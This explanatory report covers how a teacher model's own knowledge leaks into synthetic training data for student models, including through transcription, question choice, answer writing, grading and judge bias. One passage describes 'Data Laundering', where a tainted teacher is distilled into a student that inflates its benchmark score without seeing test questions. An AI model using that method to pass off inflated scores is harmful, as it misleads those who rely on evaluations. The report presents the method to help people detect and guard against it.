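# Knowledge leakage from a stronger teacher model into a student's training data

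## What knowledge leakage is and why it matters

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers inside it, until its predictions fit a large body of text. People once wrote nearly all of that text, but developers now often have one model write it for another. The model that writes, labels or grades the data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The resulting data is called synthetic. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training methods, applies that term to any training data that another AI model generated at least in part.

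Often the teacher works from a source document, such as a product manual, a textbook chapter or an old newspaper, and the developer wants the student to learn what the document contains. But the teacher was trained on far more text, and it can state a great deal from its weights alone. This is called its parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters. Knowledge leakage occurs when parametric knowledge that is neither stated in the source nor implied by it enters the data, or passes through the data into the student.

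### Teaching by probabilities and teaching by text

The practice grew out of a method for shrinking models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to copy the output probabilities of a large one, and called this distillation. They argued that even the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. An image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a low probability, but a far higher one than "carrot". A student that copies both probabilities learns something about how the classes resemble each other.

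In one of their experiments, knowledge reached a student that never saw the matching examples. They removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly, once the experimenters had raised a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. They chose the size of that correction on the test set itself, so the figure is slightly inflated. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

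For language models, the same idea is called logit distillation, after the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. At each position in a text, the student trains to match its next-token distribution p to the teacher's full distribution q by minimising −Σ q(k) log p(k), where k runs over the vocabulary. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the alternative, sequence distillation, while working on machine translation. They had the teacher generate a complete, highly probable translation of each training sentence, then trained the student on those translations as ordinary text, without the teacher's probabilities.

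Sequence distillation needs only the teacher's text output, so it works with commercial models that don't expose their internals. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes it as the more common and realistic route. Stanford's Alpaca dataset, from 2023, held 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens; by Lambert's figures, OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, held 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Also in 2023, researchers began to have large models write whole "textbooks" for small ones. Such work has no source document, and the student is meant to learn the teacher's parametric knowledge. The term "leakage" therefore makes sense only where a developer has chosen a source and means the teacher to keep to it.

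### A liner in April 1912

Suppose a newspaper paragraph from the first week of April 1912 reports that the White Star liner *Titanic* leaves Southampton for New York on Wednesday, 10 April, will call at Cherbourg and Queenstown, and is due to arrive a week after sailing. A modern teacher model turns the paragraph into five statements for a student model to learn.

| Statement | Relation to the paragraph |
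|---|---|
| The *Titanic* is a White Star liner. | Stated |
| She leaves Southampton on 10 April. | Stated |
| She will call at Cherbourg and Queenstown. | Stated |
| She is due in New York on 17 April. | Follows from it |
| She sank before reaching New York. | Neither stated nor implied |

Only the sinking is leakage. The first four statements are all grounded, meaning that the source states or implies them. The date of 17 April is not in the paragraph, but a reader can work it out from what is there, so it belongs to the paragraph's deductive closure, which is everything that follows from the source, stated or not. A crude check that flagged every new statement would catch the harmless date as well as the sinking, while an ordinary fact-check would pass both, since the ship did sink.

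Deciding what belongs in the closure takes some judgement. Adding seven days to a date requires arithmetic, which most people would allow. "She will call at a French port" requires knowing that Cherbourg is in France, which a strict experimenter might count as added information. Researchers can avoid this problem by using artificial facts in a graph, where fixed rules determine what follows, but with real documents they have to decide how much common knowledge a deduction may use.

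### A formal measure and a narrower definition

Information theory offers a general definition. Let D be the source document, K the teacher's knowledge and Y the text that the teacher writes. Leakage is then the conditional mutual information

I(Y; K | D) = H(Y | D) − H(Y | D, K),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The term H(Y | D) is the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who has the document. H(Y | D, K) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also has a full account of what the teacher knows. The difference is the part of the output's variation that depends on the teacher's knowledge and that the document cannot account for. It is zero exactly when, for any given document, better and worse informed teachers would write the same things with the same probabilities.

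Suppose half the teachers in a pool know about the liner's sinking, and we record only whether the output mentions it. If every informed teacher mentions it and no other teacher does, we can tell from the output which kind of teacher wrote it, and the leakage is 1 bit. If the informed teachers mention it half the time, the leakage falls to about 0.31 bits. If they never mention it, the leakage is zero.

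The definition needs the pool because K never varies for a single fixed teacher, so the formula would give zero whatever that teacher writes. Applying the definition therefore requires a comparison, real or imagined, with a teacher that knows less.

The formula also limits how much the student S can learn about K. If the document and the teacher's output are the student's only links to K, then I(S; K | D) ≤ I(Y; K | D), because processing data cannot add information about its source. Under logit distillation, Y must include the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. The limit no longer holds if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, because those weights are another link to K.

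Leakage in this sense is not necessarily bad. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training* (Gan and Liu, 2024) studies a closely related quantity. It splits synthetic text into a factor from the prompt and a factor from the generating model, calls the model's contribution "information gain", and argues that a student's ability to generalise depends critically on it. In this theory, synthetic data works because of the information that I(Y; K | D) measures as leakage.

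The formula is hard to use in practice because it counts everything about the teacher that shapes its text, including clear explanations, frequent use of lists and the choice of topic. For example, given a long article about the *Titanic* that mentions lifeboats once, a teacher that knows the ship's fate might write four questions about lifeboats. The article could answer all four, but the choice of topic would still carry information about K. This breadth is right for a few purposes. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), which describes building a historical language model, argues that removing modern facts from the training data is not enough because modern vocabulary and style leak as well. But most developers pick a strong teacher precisely because it writes well, and they don't want to count good prose as contamination. The quantity is also hard to compute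 for whole documents and real models.

The narrower, factual definition is more useful, so "leakage" without qualification has that meaning from here on. A statement in the data is leaked if it is true, the teacher can produce it from its weights, and the source neither contains nor implies it. A student has received leaked knowledge if training on the data enables it to produce such a fact when it could not before.

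### Errors and private records

A teacher can also add something false. If it had written that the *Titanic* docked in New York on 17 April, the paragraph would again not support the statement, but the teacher would not have passed on any knowledge.

Research on automatic summaries has already distinguished between whether a statement is supported by its source and whether it is true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare machine summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. The annotators accepted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article, but counted any other addition as a hallucination, even if it was true. For example, one article discussed a London mayoral election without giving the year, and a summary correctly added 2016. However, more than 90% of the additions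 that had no basis in the article were wrong.

A year later, *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found a higher share of true additions in summaries by a newer model, BART. It labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries. The article supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were true but absent from the article, as when "Mr Juncker" became "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", and 14.8% were absent and either false or impossible to confirm. The remaining 2% misused material from the article. About half of BART's additions from outside the article were therefore true, compared with under a tenth in the earlier study. The comparison is only indicative, because the earlier study counted text spans rather than entities, but the increase fits a finding by Maynez and colleagues that models with broad prior training made the largest share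 of true additions. If the pattern holds for today's much better informed teachers, more of what they add will be leakage and less will be error, so checking their output for truth will catch less of the problem.

Some cases fall in between. For example, a teacher may repeat a popular misconception that it absorbed in training. The misconception enters the student's data the same way a leaked fact does, and keeping the teacher to its source would stop both, but under the factual definition the misconception is an error rather than leakage.

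In privacy research, "leakage" has another meaning: the exposure of particular records from a model's training data. *Leaky Students* (2026), for example, studies attacks that work out whether a given record was among the data used in distillation. Such leakage harms the people or companies behind the records. In this report, leakage also includes public facts, such as the sinking of the *Titanic*, that pass from the teacher into the student's training data. The two kinds can overlap. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave an openly available model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it produced many near copies of its own training examples. They conclude that distillation is partly indirect training on the teacher's dataset. If one of those examples contained somebody's address and appeared in a student's data, it would be a leak in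 both senses.

### When it matters

Developers often want this transfer of knowledge. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to write reasoning examples for smaller models specifically to pass on R1's abilities, and Lambert uses "distillation" as the general word for moving capabilities from a stronger model to a student. Cao and colleagues also defend adding true information to summaries, because a reader may need to be told who Mr Juncker is. Leakage becomes a problem when the developer needs to know where a gain came from, keep the student from knowing something, or trust a test.

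A company might use a teacher model to turn its manuals into questions and answers, train a student on them, and see the student improve. If the improvement came from information in the manuals, the method should also work on documents that no teacher has ever seen, such as next year's manuals. The method will work less well on those documents if the improvement came from the teacher's own knowledge.

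In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a mid-sized model rewrite web pages in cleaner styles and found that students learned faster from a mixture of originals and rewrites. To check whether knowledge from the rewriting model explained the gain, they compared 1,000 rewrites with their originals using sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. They took the high similarity as a sign that the rewrites added no information. This is weak evidence, because one extra fact barely changes a paragraph's embedding. The paper's results also contain a likely leak. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a student trained only on rewrites scored 44.0%, while the best model trained without rewrites scored 38.9%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model had corrected misconceptions in the pages, which would mean the student learned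 those corrections from the teacher.

Other evidence suggests that the students' gains did not come mainly from the teachers' facts. The students improved little on tests of specialised knowledge. *BeyondWeb* (2025) later compared rewriting models and found that the one with the lowest benchmark score produced the best training data. The ranking itself means little, because the best and worst models differed by only about one percentage point. But if the teachers' facts were driving the gains, the better informed teachers should have come out ahead, and they did not.

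A developer may also want a student model to lack certain knowledge. Historical language models, for example, must know nothing about events after a cutoff date, because otherwise what looks like a forecast may be hindsight. Safety is a more serious reason to withhold knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models scored low on questions about the removed material, lost no measurable general ability, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge.

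Those models had no formal instruction training, though, which is the stage where a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. That stage now usually relies on synthetic data, and a strong teacher model may well contain exactly the knowledge that the filter removed. The resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured suggests that a few stray sentences from the teacher would not restore a whole field of expertise. But those sentences could still teach the student the particular facts they state, and for some hazards a few facts may be enough.

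Third, leakage can inflate test scores. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) deliberately trained a teacher on the answers to GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. They then distilled it into a tiny two-layer student using questions from a different, medical exam. The student never saw a GPQA question during training, yet it scored 73.9% on the test, close to the 77.3% scored by OpenAI's o1, then a leading model. The same kind of model without that teacher scored 25.8%, about what guessing would give.

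That student learned from the teacher's raw scores, which carry more information than text does. The effect is much smaller with text alone. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained students on a tainted teacher's answers to 3,000 general questions, and GPQA scores rose by an average of 4.8 points across four students. They also ran a control for the smallest student, whose score rose by 5.05 points with the tainted teacher and did not change with an untainted one. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 5.05-point rise amounts to ten questions on the 198-question version of GPQA they used, and most of the results come from a single training run each.

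Knowledge leakage is a worry because it can inflate a student's test scores without anyone cheating. A developer might pick a teacher without knowing that its training data included test questions. The student's score can then be inflated too, and a search of the student's own data for copied questions would find nothing.

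## How the teacher's outside knowledge enters the data

To make training data from an old newspaper, a developer must transcribe the text, choose questions about it, write the answers and discard the bad ones. Developers now often use models for all of these steps. A model trained on information that isn't in the newspaper can add that information at every step, as the April 1912 paragraph about the *Titanic* illustrates.

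| Step | What a modern teacher might do |
|---|---|
| Transcribing or cleaning the source | Read a smudged "Cher—" as "Cherbourg", knowing the ship's route |
| Choosing what to ask | Ask whether the ship carried enough lifeboats |
| Writing the answer | Answer that she never reached New York |
| Elaborating and correcting | Change "Queenstown" to "Cobh", the town's name since 1920 |
| Choosing words and style | Call her "the ill-fated liner" |
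| Grading or selecting outputs | Prefer an answer that mentions the iceberg |

Some of these additions do no harm. Reading the smudge as "Cherbourg" recovers what the newspaper printed, so the result is grounded. But guessing from background knowledge can also produce a transcript with words that were never on the page.

### Transcribing the source

Conventional optical character recognition (OCR) identifies printed letters mainly by their shape, and it makes many mistakes on old paper. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured how much these mistakes hurt training while building talkie, a 13-billion-parameter historical language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. With the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional OCR text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same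 works. Cleaning the OCR text with simple automatic rules raised that to 70%.

Vision-language models, which take an image and write text, are more accurate because they also use their knowledge of language to work out unclear words. But Levine and colleagues found that these models tended to insert modern facts into the old texts, which defeats the purpose of a historical corpus. They don't report how often this happened. They are now developing their own transcription system for historical text.

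In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 18 systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They instructed the systems that accepted such instructions to preserve spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text as illegible. The best vision-language model got a median of 1.72% of characters wrong, against 5.74% for the best conventional program. However, the vision-language models also corrected some of the original typists' misspellings, added people to clearly printed lists of names, and swapped one person or country for another in passages that were mostly easy to read. Where nothing was readable, different models wrote different plausible words.

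Most of these mistakes don't leak knowledge, because an invented name passes on no fact. But they show models writing plausible text instead of what is on the page, and a model could insert a modern fact the same way. The usual accuracy scores would barely change, since one wrong name alters only a few characters on a page. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) reports a similar tendency in Qwen, a Chinese vision-language model, which replaced many unclear words with linguistically plausible ones.

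The outside knowledge can also come from a period earlier than the text. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, gave 12 models 1,029 pages from 18th-century Russian books and expected them to modernise the spelling. Instead, they often inserted medieval letters that were already out of use when the books were printed. GPT-4o did so in 59% of files. The models had apparently learned general features of old Russian and applied them to the wrong century.

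Developers sometimes have a language model correct an existing transcript without seeing the page. In Levchenko's tests, this made the transcripts worse. A model that silently modernises vocabulary at this stage "is not improving a transcript but altering the source", according to *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026). Any change made at this stage is also hard to catch, because every later check will compare the data with the altered text.

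### Choosing the questions

As the lifeboat example showed, the choice of topic can carry outside knowledge even when the source contains the answer. A premise can do the same, as in "Why were there too few lifeboats?"

Luo and colleagues faced this problem when they trained TypewriterLM, their model with a 1913 cutoff, to follow instructions. They built the answers almost entirely from words in old source passages, but still needed matching questions. Claude Opus, a modern model from Anthropic, wrote questions for the first 1,000 answers, and human reviewers checked them for historical coherence and leaked knowledge. The researchers then trained their own pre-1913 model on those examples to write questions for many more answers. They filtered the results with another model and kept 287,860 question-answer pairs.

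This limits Claude's direct contribution to a small set that people could read in full. The reviewers would probably notice a question that mentioned television. It would be much harder to notice that the questions as a whole leaned towards topics that interest modern readers, because no single question would look wrong. If the first 1,000 questions had this bias, the historical model could have learned it and repeated it in the rest.

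### When the document and the teacher's memory disagree

Research on answer writing has focused on knowledge conflicts, in which a document contradicts the model's memory. These conflicts make a convenient test because the answer shows whether the model used the document or its memory.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) developed an automatic way to create conflicts between a passage and a model's memory. They took questions with passages that contained the answer, then replaced the answer throughout each passage with another name, date or number. For example, they changed a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 to say Taiwan instead. If a model still answers "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought, it is answering from memory. That answer also counts as leakage because the altered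 passage does not support it.

They tested only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and summarised the results as a memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of answers that repeat the original and p_s the share that give the substitute. A ratio of zero means that the model never preferred its memory. The ratio ignores answers that match neither, which were common.

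The researchers trained versions of T5, an older Google language model, to answer questions using retrieved passages. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models relied on memory more. On questions with familiar answers, the rate of returning to the original answer rose from under 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

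These figures are weaker evidence about general knowledge than they seem. Much of what the models recalled came from their question-answering training, and one model's ratio was only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not appeared there. The training had also taught them to ignore passages, because the retrieved text often lacked the answer. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. A year later, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a system that read many passages at once had ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on a trivia set.

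Recent commercial models usually follow the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, each preceded by a sentence with a false answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer. The last column covers 100 of the questions, for which the prompt included a warning that the document might be wrong and an instruction to the model to rely on its own knowledge.

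| Model | False sentence alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed it practically every time.

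Ignorance does not explain the result for the commercial models, although a model that doesn't know a fact can't use it to check the document. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. But in another version of the test, the prompt reminded each model of its earlier answer. Even on questions they had originally answered correctly, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini switched to the false answer 93% to 98% of the time.

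The second column is relevant to pipelines where the teacher drafts an answer before it sees the source. When Claude had already stated its own answer in an earlier turn, it accepted the document's version 95.3% of the time for obscure subjects but only 71.7% for well-known ones. Facts about well-known subjects are therefore the most likely to leak in such a pipeline.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to ignore their own beliefs and answer multiple-choice questions from a passage alone. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its memory in an implausible way than when the passage agreed with it. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

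Differences between the studies could explain the gap. Sun and colleagues used only beliefs that a model had expressed consistently across different wordings, so there was always a real memory to overcome. They also used longer passages and had the model write an explanation before choosing. Their most difficult passages were absurd, while Jeripity Venkata's false answers were usually the right sort of thing, such as one director's name in place of another's. Few developers give a teacher absurd documents, but a medical handbook from 1850 might look absurd to a modern model. Memory probably interferes most with old or unorthodox sources.

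The exact prompt also matters a great deal. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models generally relied more on memory, as in 2021, but model families differed widely. Replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" changed how often one model answered from memory by 95 percentage points. Training models to follow instructions made one family rely more on memory and another less. Every model followed the text more often when a fluent passage elaborated the false claim. This is mildly encouraging, since real documents are more like such a passage than a single bare sentence. Still, a developer cannot assume that a result for one teacher and prompt will hold for another.

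All of these experiments test whether a model's memory overrides the document. An accurate, up-to-date document rarely conflicts with that memory, so most leakage would be facts the document doesn't mention. A teacher could follow the text in every conflict and still add a fact it leaves out, such as that the *Titanic* sank.

### Filling gaps and choosing words

A teacher is likely to add information when a task requires more than the source contains. If it has to turn a 60-word newspaper paragraph into a 500-word explanation, it will probably draw on its memory for some of the added text. Additions are also likely when the source mentions a name, as in the "Mr Juncker" summary. The teacher may also correct apparent errors in the source, as Maini and colleagues suspected their rewriting model of doing.

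Even single-number labels can also carry background knowledge. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), Creanga and Dinu asked six models to rate the temperature described in old German weather reports on a scale from −3 to +3, relative to what was normal at the time. They compared the ratings with those of climate historians for 702 reports from 1500 to 2000. All six models rated later reports too warm relative to earlier ones, and the bias grew by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century, or 0.65 to 1.7 points over the five centuries. A student trained on such labels would learn a warming trend absent from the experts' ratings.

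Creanga and Dinu suggest that the models were applying a modern assumption that the world has warmed. The trend persisted in four models after the researchers removed explicit dates, but the remaining spelling and place names could still have revealed the period to the models. The reports also changed over time, from chronicles to newspapers, and the models may process the two differently. The effect explained only 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors, so it would be almost impossible to spot in individual labels.

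The teacher's choice of words can also leak outside knowledge. Calling the *Titanic* "ill-fated" reveals the sinking without stating it, and calling her a "pre-war liner" in 1912 reveals that a war was coming. Most stylistic habits reveal no facts, but they still matter for a historical model. Luo and colleagues argue that telling a modern model to imitate old prose does not remove these habits, so they restricted TypewriterLM's answers to the vocabulary of the source.

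### Grading and selecting

A teacher can influence a student without writing any of its training text. Developers often have one model, called a judge, score or rank outputs from another. They then train the student on the outputs the judge rated highly, or train it to make those outputs more likely.

A judge's influence is easier to bound than a writer's. Picking one of N candidate texts adds at most log₂ N bits of information to what the candidates already contain, so choosing the best of 16 adds at most four bits. The judge can also only reward what is among the candidates. If Franklin Roosevelt never appeared in a student's training data, the student will almost never name him as president in 1936, and the judge will almost never have that answer to reward. But if the student sometimes answers in lists and the judge favors lists, training on thousands of the judge's choices can make the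 student use them constantly. Grading by itself should therefore pass on the judge's preferences much more easily than new facts.

Judges can also remove facts that came from the source. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to grade answers strictly against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers matched the reference and half did not, so rejecting every answer would have scored 50%. Across the models, the most severe failures were rejections of answers that matched the false reference. When the reference instead agreed with the judge's own mistaken belief, grading was nearly as accurate as with the original reference. The judges were therefore able to do the task, but relied on their memory when it conflicted with the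 reference.

Sun and colleagues describe a real case of this. A passage stated that most sudden toothaches can be treated at home and recommended motor oil. GPT-4o was told only to check whether an answer matched the expected "Yes", so it was wrong to reject the answer because the advice was dangerous, though that might be good judgement in a medical chatbot. A developer who used such a judge to filter training data would lose answers that faithfully reported an outdated source and keep answers that corrected it.

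Better models seem to make this mistake less often. On the same science questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen that reasoned before answering still scored 85.2%, while a version of the same size without reasoning fell to 49.3%. Sun and colleagues suspect that more capable models may be worse judges because they have more beliefs that could bias their grading, but the team did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge. GPT-5's grading results are more direct evidence, and they suggest that more capable models are better judges.

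### How talkie was trained, and how it knew about Roosevelt

talkie shows how hard it is to keep a modern teacher out of the later stages of training. Levine and colleagues did not want to use existing chat data, which would have brought in modern facts and modern ideas of how an assistant behaves. They therefore took their first examples from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter writing, and trained the base model on instructions and responses drawn from them.

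This was not enough to make talkie good at following instructions, so the researchers used modern models. In the second stage, talkie responded to synthetic prompts, such as requests to summarise a document, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses. The researchers then trained talkie with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred responses more likely and the others less likely. In the third stage, they generated conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6 and trained talkie on a selection of them.

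During the second stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts kept out of training. Claude also supplied the training signal, so some of the rise could reflect its own preferences, though the improvement may well be real. One visible side effect was that an earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, came out of this stage speaking in "listicles", the numbered lists common on modern websites. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and hope to use historical models as judges in future.

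talkie also knew things it should not have known. When a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his laws. It also knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. With Claude involved in two stages of training, it would be natural to blame the teacher. But Levine and colleagues trace the Roosevelt answer to the original training text. They had used an automatic classifier to remove documents that contained anachronisms, and it missed some. Books with the wrong date in their records, or old books with modern introductions and footnotes, can easily carry later facts into such a collection.

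The two causes are easy to confuse because they produce the same symptom. Most people use only the finished chat model, which both the original text and the teacher may have influenced, so they can't tell from a correct answer about 1936 which one supplied the fact. Discussions of talkie also tend to mention both causes together. A single sentence in Willison's (2026) blog post, also titled *Introducing talkie*, names stray later text and help from modern models as the two contamination risks.

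Comparing the chat model with the base model, which has had no contact with Claude, can separate these explanations. If the base model already assigns a high probability to Roosevelt's name when prompted about 1936, the original text is enough to explain the answer. If only the chat model does so, the later stages are the likely source. The team has published both models on its model page, talkie-lm, so anyone can run this comparison.

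The answer itself is weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation. It dated the end of Roosevelt's presidency to 1937 instead of 1945 and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935 instead of 1933. The first mistake is what one might expect from a model that had seen scattered text from his first term, and Claude would be unlikely to make either. However, a student can also garble facts that its teacher stated correctly. The limits on what a judge can teach also support the researchers' explanation, at least for the second stage. They do not rule out leakage in the third stage, where Claude wrote half of each conversation and could have mentioned later events directly.

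### Judges that favour related students

If the same model both teaches a student and judges the result, it may score that student higher just because the student writes like its teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this bias in *Preference Leakage*. The student mainly picks up the teacher's style here, so this is not leakage of factual knowledge, but it can still mislead a developer who wants to know how much the student learned from the source.

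Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. They started from copies with no instruction training, in case that training had already included text from one of the teachers. Pairs of students then answered the questions in two standard tests, and the teachers judged which answers were better.

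Let a be the share of comparisons that a student wins when its own teacher judges, and b the share it wins when the other student's teacher judges. The preference leakage score is the average of (a − b)/(a + b) over the two students. If each student wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other teacher, the score is 24%. If the judge's identity makes no difference, the score is zero.

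For students built on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar for a larger student model. The bias therefore doesn't appear with every pair of teachers. Every large score involved Gemini, possibly because GPT-4o and Llama have similar enough preferences to rate each other's students as favorably as their own.

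Using a different judge helps only if it is sufficiently unrelated to the teacher. The researchers varied the relationship for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, more distant series | 2.8% |

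The score also rose steadily with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no obvious safe level. It was much lower, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between pairs of responses instead of writing the training text. This fits the expectation that a teacher passes on less by judging than by writing, although talkie's lists show that judging can still have a noticeable effect.

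Further tests point to style as the main cause. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the purpose correctly identified a student's teacher from among the three 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Bias was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming, where several answers can be good.

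The score only compares one judge with another, so it cannot be used to determine which is right. Li and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 on comparisons that people had already judged, in which one response came from a student of GPT-4. When GPT-4 disagreed with the human verdict, it tended to favour its student. The rate at which it wrongly preferred the student was 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate at which it wrongly preferred the other model. Asking GPT-4 to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

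## What the student takes from the data, including signals no reader can see

A leaked fact matters only if the student learns it, and a single mention is often not enough. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted factual statements into the training text of OLMo-7B, an open language model, and tracked the probability the model gave to the correct completions. Each encounter raised the probability, but the gain faded as training continued. The model learned a fact only by accumulating these small gains. Exact copies produced bigger gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment both had helped about equally.

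### How many repetitions a fact needs

Estimates of how many repetitions are needed vary widely. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li concluded in 2024 that five rewordings of a fact were enough. The 2026 paper still used 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language, to imitate the way facts are scattered through real text.

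*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that exact repetition helped up to about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and its performance fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving up to about 40 exposures. Paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters and slightly hurt performance at 1 billion.

Variety in the training examples also affects what a student can do with a fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated statement often gave answers that were only roughly right. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient than strict marking. Models trained on varied examples did better under strict marking when they had to apply the fact or combine it with something else.

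The student would therefore probably not retain a single sentence about the sinking of the *Titanic*. But a teacher trained on text about the sinking may mention it whenever the ship comes up, in different words each time, which would help the student learn it. If a fact leaked into one in every thousand of TypewriterLM's 287,860 question-answer pairs, it would appear almost 300 times in each pass through the data. A fact that appears in the last stage of training should also be more likely to last, because there is little later text to displace it.

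### True facts can make a student less accurate

Training a student on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it had already learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small specialised dataset) on mixtures of both kinds. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it learned them, it began to give false answers to questions it had previously answered correctly.

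*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect and cites other studies that found it in long-form writing and in ordinary instruction data. The most detailed measurements come from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 questions that it reliably answered correctly and 8,000 that it always got wrong. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on a separate set of familiar questions peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. It stayed high when the researchers left out the unfamiliar questions, which shows that the new facts caused the loss rather than fine-tuning itself.

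Researchers have disagreed about why training on new facts causes a model to make factual errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises one explanation, that the model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the unfamiliar examples in its training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that interference between similar facts was a main cause. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the invented names with codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts.

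A teacher that adds true facts about real people and places could therefore make its student less truthful overall. New facts from the source document would have the same effect, so a rise in false answers is not a sign of leakage.

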